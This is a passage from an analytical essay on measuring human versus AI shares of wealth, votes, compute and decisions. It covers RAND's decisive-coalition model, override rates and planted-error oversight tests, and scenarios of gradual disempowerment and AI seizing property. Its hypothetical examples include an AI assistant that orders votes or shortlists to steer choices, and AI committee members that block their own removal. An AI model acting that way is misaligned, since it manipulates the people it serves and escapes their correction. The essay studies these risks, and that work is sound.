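The opposite can happen too. The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but the two human blocs might be such rivals that they never vote together. The only winning coalitions would then be the two that pair a human bloc with the AI bloc. The AI bloc is critical in both and each human bloc in only one, so the AI bloc would have half the power, and the human blocs would have to compete for its support on every issue.

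Small changes in the votes also make a large difference:

| First human bloc | Second human bloc | AI bloc | AI bloc's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 49 | 2 | 33% |
| 50 | 48 | 2 | 20% |
| 51 | 47 | 2 | 0% |

The AI bloc loses all its power in the last row because the first human bloc has a majority by itself, but the second human bloc loses all its power too. The voting rule matters just as much. If the assembly in the first row required two thirds of the votes, the two human blocs would need each other but not the AI bloc, which would have no power. If it required unanimity, every bloc would have a veto and the AI bloc would again have a third of the power.

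The human share of power in this assembly could be 50%, 67% or 100%, depending on how well people cooperate. An analyst who defines humanity as a single side assumes the most favourable case. Taylor's theorem about coalitions, which underlies the argument from 99 groups, similarly assumes that all the human groups follow the coalition's plan.

No parliament gives votes to AI systems, so for now the example fits company meetings better. If two large shareholders disagreed, a small fund that always followed an AI system's voting recommendations could be in the same position as the AI bloc.

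### Decisive coalitions

Most decisions in companies and governments don't involve a formal vote, but they still need somebody's agreement. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to cover decisions made with or without a vote using the idea of a *decisive coalition*, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. The coalition is *minimal* if removing any member would leave it unable to settle the decision. If a hospital needs a doctor and a pharmacist to approve a drug, the two are a minimal decisive coalition. Adding a nurse leaves the coalition decisive but no longer minimal.

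They propose three metrics for tracking how AI changes a group's decisions:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups are able to settle things
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many of their members are humans and how many are AI systems

A committee of three humans and two AI systems illustrates how the metrics work. Each member has one vote and a majority decides, so any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Of the ten possible coalitions of three, one has all three humans, six have two humans and one AI system, and three have one human and both AI systems.

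| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 3 AIs | 4 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 3 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Before the AI systems joined, any two humans could settle a decision. Afterwards, humans can settle one without an AI vote only if all three agree, while the two AI systems together need just one human vote.

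The composition metric still gives more than one figure for the human share. In the committee with two AI systems, humans make up 60% of the members of the minimal coalitions on average, the same as their share of the seats. Only 10% of these coalitions are all human, which measures the humans' ability to act by themselves. But 100% include at least one human, so the humans can block whatever the AI systems want.

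When a third AI system joins, the humans can still block any motion by voting together, because the AI systems have three votes and need four. But the humans also need four, so they can no longer pass anything without an AI vote, including a motion to remove the AI systems from the committee. They lose the power to reverse the arrangement while still holding half the seats. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as warfare and critical infrastructure. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a human would allow this committee, so a government that wanted to be able to reverse course would need a stricter one.

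Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can erode human influence. In *disenfranchisement*, organisations remove humans from decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, they give AI systems a part in making decisions, as when the two AI systems join the committee. Replacing one of the three humans with a third AI system does both and produces the last row of the table, where the AI systems can outvote the humans. In *agenda control*, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

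All three lead towards the same formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consists of AI systems, humans have no influence unless the AI systems allow it. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says humans might not recover from this, because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations at once would be costly and complicated.

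The reasons are plausible, but they concern what AI systems and people would be like, and they don't follow from the mathematics. The formal condition can hold without any AI. A committee of three humans that decides everything unanimously has only one minimal coalition, all three members, and a country under a human dictator also has only one, the dictator alone. An analyst who watched only for a single decisive coalition would raise the alarm about both. Whether humans have lost out to machines depends on who is in that coalition.

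The model also counts a seat on a trivial committee the same as a seat on an important one, unless someone weights the decisions by importance. Unlike a simple count of human decisions, it can reveal a loss of human power before AI systems use that power. The committee with three AI systems might vote as the humans wish for years, and a tally of outcomes would miss the loss.

### Choosing the options

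Agenda control can determine an outcome even when humans cast every vote. Suppose that three people have to choose between plans X, Y and Z, and rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Chloe | Z | X | Y |

Ana and Chloe prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Chloe prefer Z to X. Each plan therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. An AI assistant arranges the meeting so that the committee votes on two plans first and then compares the winner with the remaining one:

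- If the committee starts with X and Y, X wins, then loses to Z.
- If it starts with Y and Z, Y wins, then loses to X.
- If it starts with X and Z, Z wins, then loses to Y.

The assistant can get whichever plan it likes by choosing the order of the votes, as long as people vote for the plan they prefer at each stage. It has no vote itself, so humans have 100% of both the votes and the Banzhaf power, and all three minimal winning coalitions contain only humans.

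People can avoid this trap by ranking all the options at once, and it doesn't arise when they agree. But control of the agenda can matter even when they agree. Suppose all three want to spend $50 million on repairing a power grid and prefer whichever amount is closer to that. If they reject the assistant's proposal, spending will stay at $20 million. If the assistant proposes $79 million and allows no amendments, all three will accept, because $79 million is $29 million more than they want and $20 million is $30 million less.

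The assistant has this much power only because the alternative to its proposal is so poor. If spending would otherwise stay at $45 million, the assistant could get no more than $55 million. If any member could propose an amendment, the members would choose $50 million. Measuring agenda control therefore requires knowing what happens if people reject a proposal and whether they can make their own.

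The right to amend helps only people who know what to ask for. Boudreaux thinks agenda control would be almost invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had left out. For example, if an assistant reduces 200 possible suppliers to a shortlist of three, it influences the choice by leaving out 197 that nobody sees. An auditor could have people search independently in a sample of cases and check whether they find better suppliers.

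A shortlist doesn't always take power away from the people who use it. They couldn't study 200 suppliers themselves, and an assistant that picked the three they would have liked best would help them get what they want. They lose power when the assistant chooses differently than they would have and they have no way to notice.

### Advice that people always follow

A count of decisive coalitions is based on who has the formal right to decide, so it misses cases where people always follow an AI system's advice. Suppose one human in the committee of three humans and two AI systems always copies the vote of one of the AI systems. The committee then behaves like one with two humans and three AI systems. The AI side can win every vote, and the two independent humans can win none without its help. But a count based on the official membership still gives one all-human decisive coalition and no all-AI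 ones.

If all three members of an all-human committee follow the same AI system's advice, that system settles every decision. In practice the committee has reached RAND's end state, with one decisive member, even though its formal coalitions haven't changed.

The warning signs Boudreaux suggests would reveal some of this. He proposes tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. He stresses trends because each handover of decisions may be reasonable even if thousands of them together leave nobody in charge.

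The override rate is the easiest of these to collect, but it is ambiguous. If an AI system gives bad advice in 2% of cases, a person who checks everything perfectly will override it an average of twice in 100 decisions, and a person who approves everything will never override it. Even the perfect checker has about a 13% chance of finding nothing to override in those 100 decisions. A falling rate could also mean that the advice has improved. An organisation could learn more by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows to be wrong and seeing whether anyone objects.

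It could also ask people for their own decision before they see the advice. If their first answers often differ from the AI system's but their final answers rarely do, the advice is changing decisions, though not necessarily for the worse. In his own work, Boudreaux similarly sets out his ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management took a similar precaution with human advisers. Starting with the 2025 voting season, it hid their recommendations from its staff so that people would reach their own view. A year later, it stopped buying the advisers' data on American companies. If Proxy IQ now shows recommendations to portfolio managers before they have made up their minds, the firm has dropped that safeguard for its own system.

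## What the measures show in 2026

JPMorgan's clients still own their shares and its staff are still responsible for the votes, so a measure that counts only legal ownership and formal votes would not detect the bank's AI. Worldwide, if we attribute wealth to its legal owner and votes to whoever formally casts them, the human share in 2026 is almost exactly 100%.

Governments have claimed to give AI systems formal status in only a few odd cases. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement, although the appointment decree made Rama himself responsible for it. Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems.

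Ownership has more serious loopholes. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that some AI systems could effectively own themselves, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described how this might happen under American company law. Someone sets up a company, binds it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving a company with property but no members. That remains a theory, but a program can already hold the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet and so control the money, whoever legally owns it. The world's private wealth is around $500 trillion, though, so even $1 billion in such arrangements would be 0.0002% of it.

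### Chips and brains

Chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total for the end of 2026 is probably a little over 50 million, which we can estimate in two ways:

- Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that rate to the 20.2 million gives 53 million.
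- The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13.5 million of the 20.2 million were new that year. Sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which suggests another 34 million in 2026 and a total of 54 million.

The human share of these chips is 100% if counted by legal owner and at or near 100% if counted by user, whether the user is a cloud company or a developer that rents from one. The share would be lower if counted by who decides what the chips run, because of cases like Google's agents, but no company publishes the data for that count.

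None of these counts includes the thinking people do themselves. To include it, we need to measure the brain's computation in the same unit as that of chips. The usual source is a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the whole brain.

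An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, so the chips sold by the end of 2025 could together do 4 × 10²². For the human side, we multiply Carlsmith's range by a world population of 8.3 billion. This comparison uses a different attribution rule, counting every AI chip on the AI side, whoever owns it, and every brain on the human side.

| Operations per second in one brain | AI share, end of 2025 | AI share, end of 2026 (projected) |
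|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 33% | 56% |
| 10¹⁴ | 4.6% | 11% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.005% | 0.013% |

The total computing power of AI chips overtook that of human brains some time in 2026 if we use the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, but is still only a tiny fraction of it if we use the top. Almost all of the uncertainty is about brains, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates to within a factor of about 1.5.

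At 2.6-fold growth a year, the computing capacity of chips would increase 10,000-fold, the full range of the uncertainty, in less than ten years. Chips would overtake brains around 2031 if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and around 2036 if it performs 10¹⁷. Growth may well slow before then. Epoch AI already sees some signs of slowing, although they are not statistically significant.

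### Why the conversion is contested

Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, one H100 counts as two people. This count compares what people can already do with what the chip might do if it had software that may not exist.

We could also convert in the other direction, by measuring how well brains do the work of chips. If everyone on Earth did one multiplication per second, a single H100 would do about 240,000 times as many as all of them combined. The human share of "thinking capacity" would then be zero to many decimal places. This is the index-number problem again, because the result depends on whether we use brain tasks or chip tasks, just as a price index depends on whether we use old or new prices.

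Peak operations are also a poor guide to what chips achieve. Language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. The chip often spends longer waiting for data than calculating. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares a theoretical model with 111 test runs on Nvidia chips and estimates that the chips reach about 65% of their rated computing speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. Newer chips have improved most on the kinds of work AI agents do, so the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li.

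The total also includes the many chips that Google and Meta use to choose advertisements and posts. Some of the chips counted are not yet installed, because Epoch AI counts chips on delivery and installation can take months.

Counting tokens requires no knowledge of synapses. Epoch AI estimates that two of Nvidia's recent chip types, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a large open model called Kimi K2.6. The rate depends on how much text the model processes before answering. That is 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month for each person on Earth. Someone who says 16,000 words a day produces about 640,000 tokens a month, so these chips could generate between a quarter as many and eleven times as many tokens as humanity speaks.

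The token count has its own weakness, since a weather report and a battle plan of the same length count equally. But it shows that the uncertainty isn't only about brains, because the output of the same chips running the same model varies 40-fold depending on the job.

### Energy

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, which is 1.5% of the world's electricity, or 47 gigawatts on average. The AI chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw a little over 10 gigawatts at full power, or about 20 with cooling and other overheads. People each run on roughly 100 watts of food, or 830 gigawatts in total. If we attribute energy to whatever consumes it, humans have about 98% of the combined total for people and AI chips, including overheads. If we count only the 20 watts or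 so that each human brain uses, the human share is 89%.

### Measuring decisions

The decision share is the measure most likely to have fallen, and it has the worst data. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes a range of indicators that would help:

- *Economic*: AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; the amount AI systems spend without supervision; and the distribution of wealth between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people.
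- *Cultural*: the proportion of widely consumed content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are; and how well AI systems can persuade people or move them emotionally.
- *Political*: the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can understand it; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services; and how well democratic mechanisms still work.

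The paper also suggests tracking AI's role in activities like lobbying, which turn one kind of power into another, to see how convertibility changes.

Few of these indicators have data. National accounts divide income between labour and capital and have no separate category for AI. The nearest substitute is AI-related investment. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that this investment contributed about 1 percentage point to American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. But people chose to make that investment, and it could be just as high if AI systems made no decisions.

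Nobody publishes the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or a count of the decisive coalitions that RAND's researchers want to track. JPMorgan's proxy voting is only one case. Legislative complexity is easier to measure, for instance by counting words and cross-references, but laws were getting longer well before AI could have been the cause. The website *Tracking AI Influence* tries to gather such indicators in one place.

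There is more data on how much people use AI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged using language models. Some of the sixfold rise in mathematics may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit that they use AI.

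Use at work is rising quickly too, at least among programmers. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, about 47% of developers said they used AI every day. At OpenAI, the work coding agents do for researchers, valued at the prices the company charges customers, has recently been doubling about once a month.

The volume of AI work matters for oversight because models can write more than people can read. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Most of those tokens were text that the models read, but Epoch AI estimates that the models also wrote about 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, per employee per day. An employee who read for eight hours straight at 250 words a minute would get through 120,000 words.

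So Meta's staff cannot have read more than about a sixth of what the models wrote for them. They may not have needed to, since much of it would have been intermediate reasoning, or code they could test without reading. But a count that credits every finished piece of work to the employee who requested it would miss many small choices that no human looked at.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

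The best data on how individual people hand over their judgement come from *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from a single week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and rate the conversations. A small model first removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of risk:

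- *Reality distortion*: the user could come away with false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms a delusion.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user asks the assistant to decide what is right or wrong.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over value-laden decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe ratings each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

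The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and less than 1% for software development.

"Potential" means a conversation could lead someone astray, whether or not it did. The researchers also looked for signs that it had, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude wrote. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They regard these as lower bounds, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

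The researchers compared the ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation as mild would meet it for all conversations except those that humans rated severe. The severe rates are therefore less certain than the sample size suggests.

The researchers also examined conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had left feedback. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude, the kinds of people who leave feedback, or how much users trust AI may have changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that trained its models to please users in the short term could make the problem worse.

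These figures don't measure a decision share, because the study counts conversations, and one conversation may contain no decisions or dozens. The study also treats help with technical tasks as harmless. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and a programmer who let Claude design an entire program would probably get a rating of "none". That approach is sensible for studying whether people are acting on their own values, but it leaves out much of what matters for tracking who makes economic decisions.

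### When more AI use is not a loss

The programmer might well have gained from handing over the code, since she can get more done if she knows what she wants the program to do and can tell whether it does it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection to many proposed metrics. Even if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, so adoption figures don't show which uses give people more influence and which take it away.

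This is a strong objection to most of the 2026 data. The 25% of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI could include one by a mathematician who used it to check a proof she had already found and another by a mathematician who signed a proof he couldn't follow. The 6% that credit AI with a substantial contribution are better evidence of what the machine did, but not of whether the human understood the result.

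The same post suggests adding evidence from interviews with people who use AI in a given job. An interviewer who asked the two mathematicians to explain their proofs would soon be able to tell them apart. People could also report whether they feel disempowered, but these reports may be unreliable, since the thumbs-up ratings show that people seem to like some of the conversations that carry the most risk. Interviews some months later might work better, because people would have had time to regret a decision.

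Another suggested measure tests whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist with a particular picture in mind has power over her brush because she knows what each stroke will do. Someone who types prompts into an image generator until a nice picture appears is choosing from what the machine offers. By the same reasoning, someone given a remote control for the universe with no labels on the buttons hasn't gained much power.

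The post also favours planting errors to test people whose job is to approve an AI system's decisions, and the test doesn't need many. An overseer who catches 10% of errors has only about a 4% chance of missing 30 in a row, so if someone misses all 30, their true rate is very likely below 10%. An organisation could then report both the proportion of decisions that humans approve and the proportion of planted errors they catch. If people approved 100% of decisions but caught only 5% of planted errors, it would be hard to argue that they were making the decisions.

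A commenter on the post warns that planted errors tend to be the kinds people already expect. Planted errors also test only whether the overseer notices. Someone may spot a mistake but keep quiet because reporting it would expose the company to legal liability, or report it to a department that takes months to respond. A more complete test would follow each planted error until somebody corrected it and record how long that took.

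No company or government has published results from such tests on a scale that would give a decision share for a whole industry, let alone for humanity. The table therefore has no figure for decisions:

| Measure | Attribution rule | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Legal owner | 100% |
| Votes and public offices | Formal holder | 100% |
| AI chips | Legal owner | 100% |
| AI chips | User | At or near 100% |
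| AI chips | Whoever decides what they run | Below 100%, amount unknown |
| Chips and brains, end of 2025 | All AI chips to AI, all brains to humans | 67% to 99.995% |
| Chips and brains, end of 2026 (projected) | All AI chips to AI, all brains to humans | 44% to 99.99% |
| Power for AI chips and food for people | Whatever consumes it | 98% |
| Consequential decisions | Whoever settles them | Unknown |

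## Scenarios in which the measures conflict

In 2026 humans own nearly everything and hold nearly every public office, so the measures with reliable figures rarely disagree, but they could disagree sharply later. The table describes three imaginary worlds with invented numbers. It assigns wealth and compute to their legal owners, political authority to whoever formally holds it, and decisions to whoever actually makes them.

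| Human share | Wealth | Compute | Political authority | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners only | 90% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Voters only | 30% | 20% | 100% | 30% |
| Delegation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Which world ranks best for humanity depends on how the four shares are combined. Their arithmetic mean is 76% for delegation, 45% for voters only and 35% for owners only. The geometric mean gives the same order, but the minimum puts delegation last, because humans settle only 5% of decisions in that world.

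These averages also leave out whether humans could get back what they lack. That depends on the convertibility of what they still hold. Someone with $1 million and no car is not short of transport if she can buy a car this afternoon, but she might be during a siege. For each thing humans still hold, we can ask what they could turn it into, by what route, and what would slow them down:

| From | To | Route | Obstacles |
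|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Compute | Buy chips or build chip factories | Holders refuse to sell; factories take years |
| Wealth | Decisions | Replace a company's managers | Nobody else can do the job |
| Political authority | Wealth | Tax | Capital moves abroad |
| Political authority | Decisions | Require human approval | People approve without checking |
| Decisions | Wealth | Managers keep part of what they manage | Owners notice and go to court |

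The speed of conversion matters because AI systems can convert their holdings too. If humans needed ten years to turn money into chip factories, and AI systems needed two to turn control of companies into ownership, humans might not be able to use their greater wealth in time.

### Owners only

In the owners-only world, someone who looked only at wealth would conclude that humanity had kept nearly all its influence, but someone who looked at compute, public offices or decisions would conclude that AI systems had taken over.

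People who expect humans to stay in charge after AI has taken over most work often appeal to ownership. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge replies with the history of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class owned most of the capital in almost every society and controlled its politics. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, so people with capital should have done well. Yet within 100 to 200 years aristocrats were minor players at best, even in countries that had no revolution. Beren gives five reasons:

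- *New kinds of capital*: Capital had mostly meant farmland. Factories and railways were riskier but earned much more, and industrialists who started with little soon overtook the landowners. AI could likewise create kinds of capital that today's investors neither own nor understand.
- *Indexing*: Investors can avoid guessing which businesses will succeed by buying a small piece of everything. But most of the growth came from new businesses, and many of them expanded out of their own profits without needing outside investors. Index funds today don't cover start-ups either.
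- *Leakage*: A landlord could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus because he knew what a field would yield. He didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so he couldn't set the rent high enough to take all the profit. Human investors may know just as little about AI-run businesses.
- *Dilution*: Newcomers reinvest whatever leaks to them, so the original owners' share shrinks with every round of growth.
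- *Management*: Small shareholders already leave nearly all decisions to managers, and they would find it even harder to supervise AI systems that think faster than they do.

Managers can gain control long before they own anything, so Beren thinks humans could pass the point of no return while they still own most of the economy. He doesn't expect humans to be poor, and they might live far better than people do today even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

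Beren treats dilution as close to a mathematical certainty because even a 1% leak compounds, but a leak that small dilutes owners very slowly. Suppose the economy doubles and the original owners keep 99% of the growth on their own capital. Their share of the economy falls to 99.5% of what it was. After ten doublings, when the economy is about 1,000 times as large, their share is still 95% of what it was at the start. If they keep only half of the growth, it is less than 6%. Beren's argument depends on a leak of roughly that size, and he thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value.

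### How fast a 1% share can grow

The human share can fall much faster if AI wealth grows at a higher rate than human wealth. Suppose humans hold 99% of all wealth and theirs grows by 5% a year, while AI systems hold 1% and theirs grows by 50%. The ratio of human to AI wealth starts at 99 and shrinks by a factor of 1.5/1.05, or about 1.43, every year. The two sides are equal after

ln(99) / ln(1.5/1.05) ≈ 12.9 years

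| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 126 | 8 | 94% |
| 10 | 161 | 58 | 74% |
| 13 | 187 | 195 | 49% |
| 20 | 263 | 3,325 | 7% |

By year 20, humans are more than two and a half times as rich as they were at the start, but their share has collapsed. Very little of the fall happens in the first five years, when intervening would be easiest.

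When AI wealth would equal human wealth depends far more on the gap in growth rates than on AI's starting share. If AI systems began with 0.1% of wealth instead of 1%, the two would be equal after 19 years instead of 13. If they began with 1% but their wealth grew by 10% a year instead of 50%, equality would take 99 years. Growth of 50% a year is also a strong assumption for two decades, since by year 20 the world's total wealth would be growing by 47% a year.

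People and AI systems may earn the same return on their wealth. Astral Codex Ten, summarising an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, describes a future in which everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's initial wealth grows at the same rate. That argument is about inequality among people, but it would also apply between people and AI systems.

But equal returns keep shares constant only if both sides save at the same rate. If both earn 10% a year and humans spend half their returns while AI systems spend nothing, human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%, which gives the 99 years again. Trammell and Patel expect that under full automation, which families end up rich will depend on their starting wealth, how much they save, and whether they are willing to take the right amount of risk. An AI system never eats or retires, so it could save more than any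 family. Trammell and Patel's reasoning therefore implies that the human share will fall if AI systems can own property. Trammell and Patel also doubt that returns will be equal, because the best investments are increasingly closed to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

### Is humanity like the aristocracy?

When landowners failed to invest in railways, the profits went to other people, so humanity's share of the world's wealth stayed at 100%. The same would be true of AI if AI systems couldn't own anything, because the profits from new kinds of capital would have to go to some human, even one who hadn't been rich before. Beren's points about new capital and indexing therefore explain why today's rich might lose out. But the human share falls only if AI systems accumulate wealth of their own, either legally or through companies that they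 run and humans own only on paper. His point about managers holds even if AI systems own nothing, but it predicts a fall in the decision share rather than in human wealth.

The industrialists also worked for themselves. A landowner whose factory manager handed over all the profits would have done very well out of the Industrial Revolution. Beren's remedy is therefore to allow AI agents that carry out limited tasks for people, but to prevent anyone from building agents that pursue long-term goals, copy themselves and support themselves without human oversight. He sees little economic reason to build such agents, although he thinks somebody eventually will. If he is right about the economics, the analogy describes a danger that people could avoid for some time.

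The analogy shows more convincingly how one kind of influence fails to protect another. In the late nineteenth century, cheap American grain pushed down British landowners' rents, and they couldn't prevent this despite their seats in the House of Lords. After the Lords blocked a budget that included new taxes on land, they lost their veto in 1911. Their land was still valuable, but they couldn't use it to regain their authority.

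It is less clear how badly the aristocrats did in absolute terms. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that, as far as he knew, English aristocrats became slightly poorer as the country grew richer. Beren suspects that many of their descendants are no worse off than they would have been without industrialization, since a minor rich person with a country house now has modern medicine and travel. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses his analogy to defend a peaceful loss of human power.

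### Would anyone respect the owners' property?

In the scenarios so far, AI systems have outgrown human owners without taking anything from them. Trammell and Patel's forecast also depends on secure property. They assume that property rights last, rather than predicting it, because they want to explore what follows if AI makes capital the main source of growth. Zvi thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence, and points out that powerful groups have often seized the wealth of weaker ones while respecting property among themselves.

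Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would have good reason to leave human property alone. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which is worth about $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops after 1917, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse. Assadi argues that if AI systems owned property under the same laws as humans, they would have a similar reason to protect those laws.

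*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, also recommends giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, on the grounds that trade creates value and violence destroys it. But Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to want human labour. Assadi's argument is meant to work even if humans produce nothing and live entirely off their investments.

In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objects on this point that Alaskans do useful work, whereas AI systems could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing, and every productive AI system would still feel safe. Assadi replies that newer AI systems will make today's obsolete, just as AI will have made humans obsolete. An AI system that expects to live off its savings one day therefore has a reason to oppose any rule that lets others rob the unproductive.

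This is a reasonable answer if many AI systems of different abilities develop gradually and can't be upgraded indefinitely. It fails if one system becomes powerful enough to manage without the others, because that system need not worry about being next. Assadi gives a 5–10% chance of the rapid software-driven progress that might produce such a system.

Filan also worries about a chain reaction in which one AI system seizes human property and others follow. If each of 200 systems independently has a 0.5% chance of starting this, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Assadi grants that this could happen, but thinks AI systems might police one another to protect the wider system.

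He also points out that conquerors have often left their new subjects' property alone. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. Both groups kept their wealth after losing most of their authority, but their property was safe only while that suited whoever was in power. The Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to govern, and Hyderabad's rulers lost their lands in 1948, soon after the British left.

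The Cherokee adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, as President Jefferson's policy had encouraged, and they had treaties with the United States. President Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Assadi considers this irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. Even if taking the land was against America's interest, that did not protect the Cherokee.

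Assadi doesn't expect humans to keep most of the world's wealth, even if property rights protect them from theft. He thinks AI systems will earn higher wages than people, invest the money and eventually control most property, so the owners-only world would be temporary.

Duvenaud expects the main danger to come late. Humans might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. Eventually land or energy would become scarce, and an acre that supported a few families could instead run millions of AI minds. Keeping the land for humans would look more and more wasteful to whoever made the decisions.

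In theory, the owners could escape before then by converting some of their wealth into compute. If humans own 90% of all wealth but only 20% of compute, the AI systems' 80% of compute is worth at most 10% of all wealth, so humans could buy it all for at most a ninth of what they own. But the AI systems might refuse to sell, and because they hold most public offices in this scenario, they would also decide how the courts treat human owners. The owners might also struggle to prove what belongs to them. *Keeping capital is the challenge* warns that as AI makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce, people will find it harder to verify that they are receiving everything their ownership entitles them to.

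### Voters only

In the voters-only world, humans cast every vote and hold every office, but the law lets AI systems own property, and they own 70% of it. Humanity keeps all its political authority but has only a minority share of wealth, compute and decisions. Beren expects something like this for a while, because governments have been growing stronger and welfare states more generous, which may help human political power outlast human economic power.

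Humans could use their authority to tax the AI systems. Suppose both sides' wealth grows at the same rate, and governments take 5% of AI wealth every year and give it to people, who save it. The human share rises from 30% to over 50% in seven years. If AI wealth instead grows by 50% a year and human wealth by 5%, keeping the human share at 30% takes an annual tax of 9% of AI wealth if people save all of the money, or 30% if they spend it all.

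The form of the payments therefore matters. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital:

- A *universal basic income* gives everyone cash, and people influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
- A *sovereign wealth fund* makes the state a shareholder, so it can vote on company policy and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad.
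- *Universal basic capital* gives people the shares themselves.
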